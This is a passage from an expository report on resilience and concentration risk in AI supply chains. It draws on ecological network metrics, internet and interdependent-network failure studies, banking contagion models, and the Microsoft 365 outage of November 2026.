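The ratio behaves sensibly so far, but it adds little information beyond the effective number of suppliers, which comes from the same entropy. It also has a serious flaw. A provider on standby receives no work, so its flow is zero and it contributes nothing to reserve. A buyer with a well-tested backup that it has never had to use therefore gets the same score of 1.00 as a buyer with no backup. A ratio of 0.40 also doesn't show whether the two smaller providers could take over the largest one's half of the work if it failed.

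What if all three providers rent space in the same data centre? The ratio is still 0.40, because the data centre is not in the diagram. Someone has to know about it and draw it in, as a third step between the providers and the output. Here is what happens then, compared with a network in which each provider has a data centre of its own:

| Toy network | Reserve | Ascendency ÷ capacity | Work that survives if the largest data centre fails |
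|---|---|---|---|
| One provider | 0 | 1.00 | none |
| Three providers, data centres not drawn | 2.97 | 0.40 | unknown |
| Three providers, one shared data centre | 2.97 | 0.62 | none |
| Three providers, a data centre each | 2.97 | 0.68 | half |

Adding the shared data centre to the diagram raises the ratio from 0.40 to 0.62. Adding three separate data centres instead raises it to 0.68, although that network is plainly safer, because each provider can then send its work to only one building and the formula counts this tie as extra organisation. Reserve is the same in both cases. Someone who treated a higher ratio as a warning would therefore choose the shared data centre, the design that a single fire can stop.

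Adding one layer to the drawing of the toy network changed the ratio by more than 0.2, even though the buyer divided its work in the same way. If food webs with few parts score differently from detailed ones, some of that difference may likewise come from how ecologists drew the webs rather than from the ecosystems.

### What happened to trade in 2009

The formula for fitness guarantees an optimum in the middle, because it falls to zero at both ends whatever the data. An earlier proposal, to multiply ascendency by reserve, also peaks in the middle, but at a ratio of 0.50. Plotting food webs on the curve cannot confirm the optimum, because each point's height is calculated from its ratio. Ulanowicz concedes that the points lie on the line because of "algebraic identity". The plots can only show where food webs cluster. Testing whether networks benefit from being there would require networks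 that went through a shock and a separate record of how they fared.

Kharrazi, Rovenskaya and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying the sustainability of economic resource networks*, examined six international networks, including trade in oil and in iron and steel, and concluded that they could become more efficient without becoming less robust. Kharrazi, Yarime and Trencher (2014), in *Sustainability And The Robust Delivery Of Resources*, reached the same conclusion for four networks. These findings contradict the idea that streamlining always reduces resilience. But they depend on the robustness curve being right, because the curve by definition shows any network less efficient than its peak gaining robustness as it becomes more efficient.

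Kharrazi, Rovenskaya and Fath (2017) came closer to a test in *Network structure impacts global commodity trade growth and resilience*, which used United Nations data on trade between countries in 97 classes of goods from 1996 to 2012. For each class, they calculated ascendency and reserve per unit of trade, and compared growth before and after the recession of 2009. The more efficient networks had grown faster, though the long-term correlation was only 0.28, so efficiency accounted for about 8% of the variation in growth. The more efficient networks also lost more growth after the recession than those with more reserve. Reserve had not held back long-term growth.

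These results support the distinction between ascendency and reserve, but they fit the curve poorly. Nearly all the trade networks had more reserve than the supposed optimum. Rubber had a ratio of about 0.11, for instance, while live animals, one of the most tightly organised trades, had 0.37, almost exactly 1/e. On that side of the peak, robustness should rise with efficiency, yet the more efficient networks suffered more in 2009. The evidence comes from a single recession, and goods differ in ways unrelated to the shape of their trade networks, such as how easily buyers can postpone a purchase. Still, it is better evidence than a network's position on the curve, and it weakens the earlier reassurance that trade could become more efficient without losing resilience.

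Kharrazi and colleagues doubt that anyone can or should prescribe an optimum for an economy. They add that the score does not distinguish between kinds of shock, though a network may withstand one kind and not another, like the corn crop of 1970. The 2009 paper that introduced the curve also leaves open how well, "if at all", the analysis applies to economies.

### Whether AI can borrow a target

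This work does not provide a numerical target for AI, because its benchmarks give conflicting results. The toy network, with shares of 50, 30 and 20%, has a ratio of 0.40. It is too fragmented by the 2009 optimum of 0.46, so its buyer should concentrate more of its work, and a split of 70, 20 and 10% would be almost ideal. The same network is too concentrated if the target is 1/e (about 0.37), and the buyer would need a fourth provider, because even three equal ones score 0.39. Its ratio is exactly right if the target is the cluster that Ulanowicz reported in 2013.

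Choosing one of these values would not help much, since the curve is so flat. With the peak at 1/e, two equal providers have a fitness of 0.94 and seven have 0.95, yet few people worried about concentration would consider those markets equally safe. There is also more than one way to calculate the ratio. Merlin and Ramousse's *Entropy partitioning reveals an organization–adaptability window in open flow networks* offers several formulas for a network's degree of organisation, one with adjustable weights.

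Some engineers have adopted the score as a design goal anyway. *An Ecological Robustness-Oriented Approach for Power System Network Expansion* (2021) compares five power grids with 38 food webs and finds that the grids score much lower because they have fewer parallel routes. Its redesigned grids, with added and altered connections, score higher in every case. *An Extended Model for Ecological Robustness to Capture Power System Resilience* (2023) extends the approach to other features of a grid, including duplicate components. Because a computer searches for the design with the highest score, a higher score alone is no evidence of a safer grid. A more informative test is to remove a line or a power station and see whether customers still have electricity.

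An AI buyer would learn more from the same check than from the ratio. The check needs the same map of flows, with the data centres included, and each provider's spare capacity, which the ratio leaves out. The buyer can then remove one provider or building at a time and add up how much of its work the others could take on. In the toy network, losing a shared data centre stops all the work, whereas at least half continues if the providers use separate ones.

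## Failure and contagion in networks: the internet and the banks of 2008

A buyer with three AI providers can work out what would happen if any one of them failed. Physicists have simulated such failures in networks with thousands of parts and found that the damage depends heavily on which parts fail. Economists later studied a related problem in banking, where one bank's failure can cause another's.

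### Accidents and attacks

Albert, Jeong and Barabási (2000), in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, built two artificial networks, each with 10,000 points, or nodes, and 20,000 links. The first, a random network, linked nodes purely by chance, so most nodes had close to the average of four links. The second grew one node at a time, and each new node was more likely to link to nodes that already had many links. It ended up with thousands of nodes with only a few links and a small number of hubs with very many. Physicists call this kind of network scale-free.

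They then removed nodes at random to imitate accidents, or started with the node with the most links and worked down to imitate an attack. As the nodes disappeared, they measured the average number of steps between two nodes and the size of the largest group of nodes still connected to one another.

Removing 5% of the nodes at random made no difference to the distances in the scale-free network, but removing the best-connected 5% doubled them. In the random network, distances grew steadily, and it hardly mattered which nodes went first. They ran the same tests on a map of the internet, in which each of the 6,209 nodes was a whole network under one operator, and on a sample of 325,729 web pages. This is the share of nodes each network lost before it fell apart:

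| Network | Random removal | Best-connected first |
|---|---|---|
| Random network | 28% as reported, 75% by a later formula | 28% |
| Scale-free network | no clear breaking point | 18% |
| Internet, by operator | no clear breaking point | 3% |
| Sample of web pages | no clear breaking point | 6.7% |

Most nodes in a scale-free network have few links, so an accident usually removes a node that few paths run through. A targeted attack does more damage because it removes the hubs that connect these smaller nodes.

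The 28% for random removal is probably wrong. *Statistical mechanics of complex networks*, a later review by Albert and Barabási, explains how to calculate the breaking point. A network holds together as long as the node at the end of a random link has, on average, more than one other link. In a large random network with four links per node, this average is also four. If a share f of the nodes fails, it drops to 4 × (1 − f), which reaches one when f is 75%. In a scale-free network, a random link is likely to lead to a hub, because hubs have so many of the links. The average is therefore very high, and nearly all the nodes have to fail before it drops to one.

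This correction makes hubs look less useful as protection against accidental failures. Few real networks lose three quarters of their parts by accident, so a network without hubs would usually stay connected too. Hubs do clearly make a network more efficient. Before any removals, the scale-free network had shorter paths than the random one with the same number of links.

Tolerance of accidents also depends on hubs being rare rather than reliable. If one node in a thousand is a hub, a random failure has a 0.1% chance of hitting one. But three developers receive about 95% of companies' spending on AI models, according to Menlo Ventures, so an accident at any of them is a hub failure. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that such a market would tolerate accidents.

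### How engineers built the real internet

Engineers objected that the internet's routers, the machines that direct its traffic, are not wired like a scale-free network. In *The "robust yet fragile" nature of the Internet*, Doyle, Alderson and colleagues (2005) drew several networks whose nodes had the same numbers of links but different wiring. (The engineer John Doyle is not the Doyle who wrote *Altered Harvest*.) One network had its hubs in the centre. Another followed the design of Abilene, an American academic network with fast long-distance links between routers in 11 cities. Its core routers had only a few links each, and any router with many links was at the edge, where its loss would cut off only the local users it connected.

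Cost and technology explain this design. A router can process a limited amount of data per second, so it can serve many slow links or a few fast ones. Long-distance links are expensive, so operators combine local traffic before sending it across the country. Doyle and colleagues calculated that the network based on Abilene could carry 576 gigabits per second, while the one with central hubs could carry only 4.9 because the hubs became bottlenecks.

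They also removed routers in the most damaging order and redirected the remaining traffic. The network with central hubs was as fragile as Albert and colleagues had predicted. The network based on Abilene carried more traffic after heavy damage than the hub network did when intact.

The 3% in the earlier experiment came from a map of operators, not routers, so this objection doesn't directly refute it. But the objection also applies to maps of operators. *Uncovering the Dependence of Cascading Failures on Network Topology* compared such maps with artificially rewired versions and found that the number of links at each node was not enough to determine how well a network survived attacks. Removing an operator also means shutting down all of its equipment at once, which is much harder than disabling a router.

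In AI, therefore, a supplier's number of customers is a poor guide to how much damage its failure would do. Losing a developer whose million customers can all switch within a minute may do less damage than losing a power substation that serves one data centre where several developers rent space.

Doyle and colleagues argue that the internet's real weakness is parts that keep running and do harm, as with viruses, spam, or floods of junk traffic that overwhelm a website. Engineers call this "failing on". The internet's protocols, the rules by which machines exchange data, protect much less against it than against "failing off", when a part stops working and traffic can flow around it.

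An AI service can fail by no longer answering or by giving plausible but wrong answers. If it stops answering, the customer's software can detect the failure and switch to a backup. Plausible wrong answers don't trigger that switch, so a second supplier helps only if someone compares the two models' answers and the second model doesn't make the same mistake.

### When two networks depend on each other

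Power stations need communication networks to control them, and communication networks need electricity. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) models two networks that depend on each other in this way. Each node is paired with a particular node in the other network, and it works only if its partner works and it is still connected to the main body of its own network.

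Suppose both are random networks with an average of four links per node, and half the nodes in the first one fail. A single network would lose some further nodes that the failures had cut off, and would settle with 40% of its nodes working. With two networks, the partners of all the lost nodes fail as well. Their failure cuts off more nodes in the second network, whose partners in the first then fail, and so on. Working through the equations gives the share of nodes that still work after each round:

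| Stage | One network | Two dependent networks |
|---|---|---|
| Initial failure | 50% | 50% |
| First round | 40% | 40% |
| Second round | 40% | 25% |
| Third round | 40% | 13% |
| Fourth round | 40% | 0% |

A single network of this kind shrinks gradually and disappears only when 75% of its nodes have failed, while the pair collapses when about 39% fail. Just before that point, 31% of all nodes are still working, and a slightly larger initial failure leaves none. An operator watching the pair lose nodes would get little warning of the collapse.

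Hubs make accidents less harmful in a single network, but they also lose this protective effect when two networks depend on each other. A hub may depend on a weakly connected node in the other network, and it fails when that node is cut off. Buldyrev and colleagues found that, for the same average number of links, a pair of networks was more vulnerable when the links were distributed more unequally.

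The standard example is the blackout in Italy on 28 September 2003. As Havlin, Araújo and colleagues (2010) describe it in *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks*, one power station fails and four communication servers lose electricity. Three more servers lose their connection to the rest. The power stations that rely on those servers then shut down, and the blackout spreads over more than half of the system.

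That sequence is weak evidence about the real blackout because it comes from running the model on a map of Italy, with each server assigned to the nearest power station. Havlin and colleagues call the picture a "cartoon". *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) states that failing communications sped up the failure of the grid. If so, the feedback was real, but this doesn't show how much of the blackout it caused. *Robustness of Interdependent Networks* (2013) looked for the smallest set of failures that would bring down both Italian networks completely. It concluded that parts of them were very vulnerable but that the whole was robust to total failure, unlike the random networks in the model.

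Partly separating two networks can prevent a sudden collapse. Havlin and colleagues describe simulations in which some nodes could work without a partner in the other network, like servers with emergency power. The system collapsed suddenly when 80% of the nodes depended on the other network, but declined gradually, much as a single network would, when only 10% did. Equipping some servers with generators can therefore protect servers that have none, because fewer failures pass back and forth between the networks.

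Most dependence in AI runs in one direction. A developer needs a data centre, but the data centre can usually operate without that developer's model. A fire there would stop every model in the building, which is a common-cause failure, but losing the models would not cause further failures in the data centre. The dependence would run both ways if a cloud company managed its servers with an AI model that ran on those same servers. A fault could then disable the tool that engineers needed to repair it. As with the Italian servers, the remedy is to keep some way of managing the machines that works when the model is down.

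### Banks that become alike

Banks can bring one another down through the loans between them, but they can also fail together without owing each other anything. *Systemic risk in banking ecosystems* (Haldane and May, 2011) examined both dangers after the financial crisis that began in 2007. Andrew Haldane worked at the Bank of England, and Robert May was the physicist who had shown in 1972 that a large, randomly connected ecosystem becomes unstable when m × a² exceeds 1, where m is the average number of links per species and a is their average strength. Haldane and May suspected that finance had become more complex in a similarly dangerous way.

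They also describe a conflict between the safety of each bank and the safety of all of them, a point they credit partly to Beale and colleagues. Before the crisis, banks diversified their holdings to protect themselves, but many became more alike as they did so, with similar loans, similar sources of funding and the same kind of risk model.

Suppose there are two banks and two assets. Each asset's value next year is equally likely to be anything from £0 to £100, and the two values are independent. Each bank owes £10 and fails if its holdings are worth less than that. If each bank holds a different asset, each has a 10% chance of failing, and the chance that both fail is 10% of 10%, or 1%.

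If the two banks swap half of their holdings, each owns half of both assets and fails if the two values add up to less than £20. If every possible pair of values is a point in a square with sides of 100, the failures fill a triangle in one corner with two sides of 20. The triangle's area is 200 out of 10,000, so each bank's chance of failure is now 2%, a fifth of what it was. But because their holdings are identical, the banks always fail together, so the chance of joint failure has doubled from 1% to 2%.

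The banks could also swap only a quarter of their holdings:

| Share swapped | Chance that a given bank fails | Chance that exactly one fails | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 18% | 1% |
| A quarter | 2.7% | 2.7% | 1.3% |
| Half | 2% | 0% | 2% |

Swapping a quarter gives each bank more than 90% of the available protection, with only a third of the increase in joint failures. The best of these options depends on how much worse it is to lose both banks than to lose one. If losing both is less than four times as bad, the banks should swap half. If it is between four and 46 times as bad, they should swap a quarter. If it is more than 46 times as bad, they should not swap at all.

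The effect grows with the number of banks. Haldane and May's formula covers N banks and N assets, where each asset has a chance e of ruining a bank that holds nothing else. If every bank holds an equal share of every asset, the chance that they all fail is (N × e)^N ÷ N!, as long as N × e is no more than 1. (N! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to N.) If each bank holds a different asset, the chance is e^N. With five banks and a 10% risk per asset, diversifying makes total collapse 26 times more likely, although the chance is still only about one in 3,800.

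Haldane and May offer tentative evidence that this happened in practice. The world's five largest banks had become more concentrated over the previous decade and were in trouble, while the five largest hedge funds were less concentrated and had fared much better. The comparison is small, and banks and hedge funds differ in many other ways, so it can't establish the cause. Scientific American's *Can ecological models explain global financial markets--and make them more stable?* reports the response of the physicist Neil Johnson, who argued that toy models need rigorous statistical testing before anyone bases policy on them, and compared relying on them to flying in a paper plane enlarged to the size of a 747. The economist Thomas Lux was more favourable, and thought it essential to use existing knowledge about networks to study systemic risk.

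### Debts that absorb small losses and spread large ones

Failure can also spread through loans. If a bank cannot repay what it owes, its creditors lose money. A creditor can absorb a loss up to the size of its capital, the difference between what it owns and what it owes. If the loss is larger, the creditor fails too and passes the rest on to its own creditors. May and Arinaminpathy (2009) explored this in *Systemic risk* with simple models of banking systems, which Haldane and May later used.

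In *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*, Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015) modelled banks that borrow from one another and must pay outside creditors, such as depositors, before they repay other banks. They found that the safest pattern of loans between the banks depends on the size of the loss.

A simplified example with eleven banks shows why. Each bank has £5 million of capital and large debts to other banks, and one of them fails and cannot repay some of what it owes. The loans could form a ring, in which each bank borrows from just one other, or a complete network, in which every bank borrows equally from all the rest. The banks could also form two separate groups, so that the failed bank has borrowed from only four others.

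| Pattern of loans | Further failures after a loss of £18 million | Further failures after a loss of £80 million |
|---|---|---|
| Ring | 3 | 10 |
| Complete network | 0 | 10 |
| Two separate groups | 0 | 4 |

In the ring, the whole loss of £18 million falls on one creditor. It can absorb only £5 million, so it fails and passes on £13 million. The next bank also fails and passes on £8 million, and the one after that fails and passes on £3 million, which its creditor can absorb. In the complete network, each of the ten creditors loses £1.8 million and survives.

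A loss of £80 million is more than the other ten banks can absorb, since together they have only £50 million of capital. If they share it equally, each loses £8 million and all ten fail. If they are in separate groups, four fail and six are untouched, because the failed banks' depositors and other outside creditors bear the rest of the loss. The separation provides containment, a barrier that keeps a local failure from spreading to the rest of the system. It does this at the expense of people inside the affected group, and doesn't reduce the total loss.

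Other routes of contagion get stronger as they spread, rather than dividing a fixed loss among more creditors. Haldane and May point out that a bank in trouble may sell assets quickly, which lowers their price and weakens every other bank that holds them. Banks that fear a shortage of cash may also stop lending to other banks, which then stop lending too. Haldane and May think falling asset prices are almost certainly a more important source of contagion than losses on loans.

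They recommend larger reserves for the banks whose failure would do the most harm, regardless of how likely each bank is to fail. They also recommend splitting the system into more separate parts and preserving differences between banks. But one of their proposals increases concentration. Banks that trade complex contracts directly with each other create a tangle of obligations. A central clearing house between every buyer and seller can replace the tangle with a single hub, which lowers risk if the hub is extremely robust.

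### Which results apply to AI

An outage at OpenAI does not reduce Anthropic's capital or spread a fixed loss across a chain of creditors, so the results about loans don't describe an ordinary technical failure. Acemoglu and colleagues make a similar distinction between debts and supplies. A bank's debts have a threshold beyond which it defaults, whereas in their earlier models of trade between industries, a shortage of supplies reduces output more smoothly. In that earlier work, the risk of a large downturn depended on whether a few industries supplied a disproportionate share of the others, rather than on the number of links. AI providers sell a service to their customers, so this work is the closer comparison, and it identifies concentration as a source of risk.

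Even so, AI services can have a threshold of their own, because demand can move from a failed service to others. *Statistical mechanics of complex networks* notes that when a busy router fails, its traffic goes to others that may not have room for it. Similarly, when a model stops working, its customers could switch to a competitor that may not have the capacity to serve them.

In the earlier pooling example, four suppliers each had 40 units of capacity and an average demand of 25. If one fails on an average day, its 25 units of demand move to three suppliers with 45 units to spare. If two fail, 50 units move to two suppliers with only 30 to spare, and all the customers may get worse service or none. Like the banks' capital, spare capacity completely absorbs a small shock but not a large one. The suppliers can contain the damage by turning away new customers, which protects existing customers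 just as separate groups of banks protect their members.

Real market shares make this harder. Menlo estimates that Anthropic has 55% of company spending on models, which leaves 45% for its competitors. To replace Anthropic completely, they would have to handle about 2.2 times their usual business, assuming that spending is proportional to computing used. A smaller provider's failure would be much easier to absorb.

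The danger of becoming alike does not depend on debts, so it can apply to AI. But the arithmetic differs from that of the two banks. Suppose two hospitals each use a different AI developer, and each developer is down 10% of the time for unrelated reasons. Each hospital is without service 10% of the time, and both are without it at once 1% of the time. If both hospitals instead sign contracts with both developers, and either developer can serve both hospitals alone, the hospitals lose service only when both developers are down. Each hospital's downtime falls from 10% to 1%, and the chance that both are without service at once stays at 1%.

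The banks did worse because their gains and losses add up, so a disastrous year for one asset could ruin both banks even if the other asset only had a bad year. A working AI service can fully replace a failed one if it has enough capacity. Suppose neither developer can serve both hospitals, and the extra demand makes its whole service fail. Then a fault at either developer cuts off both hospitals. That happens 19% of the time, and each hospital is nearly twice as likely to lose service as it was with a single supplier. Whether sharing a backup is safe depends mainly on spare capacity. Spare capacity doesn't prevent wrong answers, however, and two hospitals that rely on the same model can make the same mistakes while the service is running perfectly.

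Buyers also have too little reason to prevent this. In a 2013 version of their paper, Acemoglu and colleagues found that banks consider how their decisions affect their immediate creditors but ignore the effects on the rest of the network, so the network they form can be worse for society than a planned one. Similarly, a hospital choosing a backup benefits from picking the best available service and has no reason to ask how many other hospitals have picked the same one. This supports Haldane and May's argument for stricter requirements on the institutions that matter most to everyone else. Regulators have since begun to apply such requirements to some of the technology suppliers that banks use.

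The results about debt could still apply to AI companies because of their financial ties. A developer that rents computing on a long contract owes money to the data-centre owner, which may have borrowed to buy its chips. If the developer cannot pay, the owner may default on its loans and cancel orders with the chip supplier. If the supplier also owns shares in the developer, it loses both a customer and an investment. Acemoglu and colleagues cite work by Elliott, Golub and Jackson in which one bankruptcy can set off others among companies that own parts of one another. How far bankruptcies would spread among AI companies depends on how much they owe compared with the capital they have to absorb losses. Unlike a fire, a bankruptcy would leave the chips and buildings intact. A new owner could keep them running, though customters might lose service while lenders and courts decided who that should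 be.

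## The Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026 and the debate on software uniformity

On 12 November 2026, a fault in one set of Microsoft servers cut off email for millions of people around the world for most of a day. Microsoft had plenty of these servers, spread over many regions, with barriers meant to keep a failure in one region from reaching the others. But the servers shared a bug, and the barriers failed.

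### How the servers failed

Microsoft 365 is a bundle of office services that includes Exchange Online for email, Teams for chat and meetings, and the AI assistant Copilot. Connections to Exchange Online first pass through gateway servers. In July, Microsoft installed a Windows fix made only for these servers, and it ran without trouble for more than three months, according to Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026).

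The fix contained a bug that caused lock contention. A lock lets only one processor core at a time use a shared piece of data, so if too many cores need the same lock, they spend their time waiting instead of working. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the contention used up the servers' processing power and memory, and that it was worse on newer machines because they have more cores. Microsoft's load tests had focused on weaker machines because, according to *Microsoft bug undetected since July triggered worldwide outage* (The Straits Times, 2026), the company usually looks for the weakest link in its cloud, which tends to be old hardware.

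Just after 8 p.m. in New York on 11 November, an automated system took the routine step of moving Teams traffic onto the gateway that Exchange used. Nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was already offline. Microsoft first attributed this to an unrelated fault, but its final account, the *Post Incident Report* (2026), attributes the loss to planned maintenance. About 15 hours after the Teams move, as American business traffic approached its daily peak, servers began to freeze in large numbers.

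According to Microsoft, the gateway could have handled all of this at once without the bug, so in theory it had enough spare capacity. But when a server froze, an automated system sent its traffic to servers that still worked, and they froze too. Within two hours, more than 80% of the servers had stopped responding. *Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage* (Spiker, 2026) notes, based on data from the tracking site Downdetector, that users in 74 countries and territories reported problems within about an hour.

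### Why the barriers mattered more than the number of servers

Here is a simplified version of the problem. A company has four regions with 100 gateway servers each, and 14 in each region are out for maintenance. A hidden bug freezes any server that carries more than 80 units of traffic. One region is at its daily peak, with 7,000 units, and the other three have 5,000 each. In the busy region, the 86 working servers carry 81.4 units each. One freezes, which leaves 82.4 for each of the others, and soon the whole region is down. The company then has to decide what to do with the 7,000 units:

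| Response | Load on each server in the other regions | Share of all traffic still served |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the traffic in the failed region | 58 | 68% |
| Move all of it to the other regions | 85, so they fail too | 0% |
| Move only as much as they can take | 80 | 94% |

Ten times as many servers with ten times the traffic would give the same percentages. More servers for the same traffic would help prevent the first failure, since the busy region would have been safe with all 100 working. But after that failure, the rule for moving traffic determines whether the company loses a third of its service or all of it.

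Moving only as much traffic as the other regions can take seems best, but the company has to know that the limit is 80. Microsoft did not know about the bug, so it would probably have set the limit at what a healthy server could handle. A fixed barrier works even if nobody knows the limit, but it prevents regions from taking each other's traffic during small problems. If all four regions had shared their traffic evenly from the start, each server would have carried 64 units and none would have frozen. Loans between banks involve the same trade-off, because they absorb small losses but spread large ones.

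Microsoft did not explain in its preliminary account why its regional barriers failed, but Office Watch reports that the company said Exchange Online could not switch to another gateway "for scale reasons". Microsoft's earlier record on containment is mixed. On 23 July 2026, a faulty maintenance process removed network routes in its West US region. *Microsoft Azure outage* (w.media, 2026) describes several hours of disruption, and Microsoft reported difficulties for customers in North America. But *Why Localized Failures Go Global*, by Hicks and Collins, analyses another Microsoft 365 outage in which a local fault disrupted the service worldwide.

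Companies can also contain a fault by releasing an update to a few machines first and waiting to see what happens. Microsoft's *Azure status history* describes such gradual updates for network gateways in its Azure cloud. In an incident that ended on 1 October 2026, one of these updates caused trouble as it moved from region to region, and engineers paused it. Gradual release works when a fault appears soon after the update. The July bug appeared only under a heavy load, which came more than three months later, after Microsoft had installed the fix worldwide.

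### A day to recover

Microsoft took about 15 hours to identify the fault and start installing a repair. Its usual tools for undoing an update could not reverse a change that was several months old, so engineers wrote a new update to restore the earlier code. Restarted servers also kept failing because the waiting traffic overwhelmed them. According to Infoblox's *Anatomy of a Cascading Failure* (2026), customers' own software delayed the recovery by repeatedly trying to reconnect. In the simplified example, if the company restarted ten servers in the busy region while all 7,000 units waited, each would receive 700 units, almost nine times its limit. Microsoft brought its servers back in batches, beginning with Asia Pacific and then Europe.

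Infoblox, using traffic data from outside Microsoft, puts the length of the outage at almost 18 hours. 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* reports that Microsoft's final account put it at 23 hours and 50 minutes, with effects that varied by region and time. The shorter figure probably leaves out the partial failures at the beginning and end.

Little of the damage was permanent. Slashdot's *Microsoft Admits Some Emails Bounced During Global Outlook Outage, Reveals New Failures* (2026) quotes a news report that Microsoft eventually delivered all queued business email, but some messages to personal mailboxes inactive for more than 30 days bounced. The outage also delayed the automatic removal of malicious emails, and some users may have seen an option to skip a safety check on links. In Holling's terms, this was a failure of engineering resilience because the system returned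 to its normal state, but slowly.

Because Microsoft ran the servers, it could repair the service for every customer without anyone having to install anything, which supports the claim that concentration makes repairs easier. But the outage weakens the claim that central control makes repairs fast, because finding the fault took most of the time. Copilot had problems too, mainly in features that relied on Exchange. A second AI model on standby would not have solved those, because it could not have read the mailboxes either.

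### Two earlier failures

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration file to its program on customers' Windows computers. The file made the program read memory it should not have. Because the program runs in the core of the operating system, this crashed the whole computer, and many computers crashed again whenever they restarted. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers had crashed by then. These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to airlines, banks and hospitals.

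Amazon's outage of October 2025 began in US-EAST-1, its cloud region in northern Virginia. A region contains several availability zones, which are groups of data centres with separate power and networks. For safety, Amazon ran three independent copies of a program that updated the internet addresses of a widely used database service. One copy fell behind and overwrote the current addresses with an old set. Another then deleted that set because it was out of date, leaving the database with no address. Separate zones gave no protection because they all relied on the same address record. CRN's *Microsoft's Eight-Hour Azure Outage* puts the potential losses at hundreds of millions of dollars.

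| | CrowdStrike, 2024 | Amazon, 2025 | Microsoft, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What customers shared | a security program on their own computers | a database address in one region | a gateway for email |
| Why the fault spread | the file went to all customers at once | other services needed the database | traffic moved from frozen servers to working ones |
| Time to correct the original fault | 78 minutes | under 3 hours | 15 hours to start |
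| Time until service was mostly normal | several days | about 15 hours | about 24 hours |

CrowdStrike corrected its mistake fastest but took longest to recover, because technicians had to repair many of the computers by hand. Uniform software can therefore be harder to restore on customers' own machines than in a provider's data centre. Open AI models, which run on the user's hardware, are closer to the CrowdStrike case.

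### Six outages in six days

Five other large organisations had serious outages within days of Microsoft's. Kerravala (2026), in *Six days, six outages*, lists them:

- On 13 November, Workday, which sells software for managing staff, had an outage that affected more than 10,000 companies.
- The same day, a telecommunications failure led the US Federal Aviation Administration to halt departures nationwide, and airlines cancelled 12,462 flights.
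- On 16 November, United Airlines pilots could not get the final weights of their aircraft.
- Also on 16 November, a software bug in JPMorgan Chase's own hardware systems kept customers out of their accounts.
- On 17 November, an internal update disrupted Apple's online services.

As far as anyone knows, these failures were unrelated and none was a cyberattack. Six such outages can occur this close together by chance. Suppose large organisations have a combined average of two major outages a week, all independent. The chance of six or more in any given week is only 1.7%, but the chance of at least one such week in a year is 58%. With an average of one outage a week, the yearly chance falls to 3%. The true average depends on what counts as major, so the cluster is weak evidence either way, and only an investigation of each failure can establish whether they share a cause.

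Workday's outage came from an unintended connection between its live databases and its disaster recovery system. Amazon's three copies of one program had interfered with each other in a similar way. Backups add parts and connections that can cause new failures.

In *Outage Chaos*, written for the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, Mir (2026) uses that week's failures to argue against relying on a few cloud companies. Mir wants stronger antitrust enforcement and rules that make services interoperable (able to work with competitors' services). Interoperability would make it easier to keep a second email provider, which might have helped on 12 November. But the examples include banks, and leaving the big clouds would not have prevented JPMorgan's bug, which was in systems that it ran itself.

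### Should everyone run the same software?

Security researchers have argued about uniform software for more than twenty years. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Bace and colleagues, 2003) warned that the dominance of Windows was a danger in itself, because an attacker who found one flaw could use it against nearly every computer. It also argued that Microsoft tied its products together to keep customers from leaving, which made the software more complex and created more flaws. The paper proposed, among other things, that no operating system should run on more than half of the computers in a government or critical industry. A trade association that had campaigned against Microsoft published the paper, though this doesn't affect the logic.

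Under a 50% limit, the Slammer worm of January 2003 would have spread more slowly, but still far too fast for people to respond. The worm attacked Microsoft's database software by sending copies of itself to random internet addresses, and at first the number of infected machines doubled about every 8.5 seconds. With half as many vulnerable machines, each copy would have been half as likely to find one, so the number would have doubled about every 17 seconds. The limit would have protected the other half of the machines, which is a benefit if they can take over the work of the infected ones.

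Six months before the Slammer worm attacked, Microsoft released a patch for the flaw that the worm exploited. The victims ran the same software as customers who stayed safe, but had not installed the patch. This suggests that uneven maintenance can matter as much as uniform code.

Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, develop this point by dividing attacks according to what they exploit:

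| Attack exploits | Example | Effect of uniform software |
|---|---|---|
| Bad settings | an administrator leaves a default password in place | helps, because experts can choose safe settings for everyone |
| Flaws in the code | a worm uses a programming error | harms, because one attack works everywhere |
| Misplaced trust | an intruder logs in with a stolen password | makes little difference |

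For flaws in the code, they recommend keeping the same program but varying each copy automatically. For example, a computer can load the parts of a program into random places in memory, so that an attack that depends on finding something at a particular location will usually fail. This costs much less than writing a second program, but it would not have prevented the Microsoft outage, because rearranging memory doesn't change how cores wait for a lock. A gateway written separately by another team would probably not have had the same bug, but Microsoft would have had to build and maintain two gateways, each with enough capacity to help if the other failed.

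Defenders of large providers reply that most customers would do worse on their own. The history of Exchange partly supports them. In early 2021, attackers used flaws in Exchange to break into tens of thousands of organisations that ran it on their own servers. Exchange Online did not have those flaws. In 2023, however, a hacking group used a stolen Microsoft key to forge logins and read email at about 22 organisations that used Exchange Online, including US government departments. An official US review concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion. A large provider may make fewer mistakes, but its mistakes give an intruder access to many customers.

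The same distinction applies to outages. A company whose own mail server is down for 30 hours a year would have less downtime with Microsoft, even if an outage like this one lasted a full day. Suppose 1,000 companies each lose 24 hours a year. If they run separate servers that fail independently, on average fewer than three are down at any moment. If they share one provider, all 1,000 lose the same day. The total downtime is identical, and the shared day is worse only if the companies need each other as substitutes or if the harm grows faster than the number affected. People without email for a day can often telephone, but hospitals that all lose a diagnostic system at once may have nowhere to send urgent patients.

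The November outage is a stronger argument for reliable barriers inside a large provider and a fallback that doesn't use the same gateway than for simply having more providers. Four companies with the same gateway software would all have had the bug. Keeping their systems separate might still have limited the damage, because one company's frozen servers would not have sent their traffic to the others.

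### A shared standard with a replacement ready

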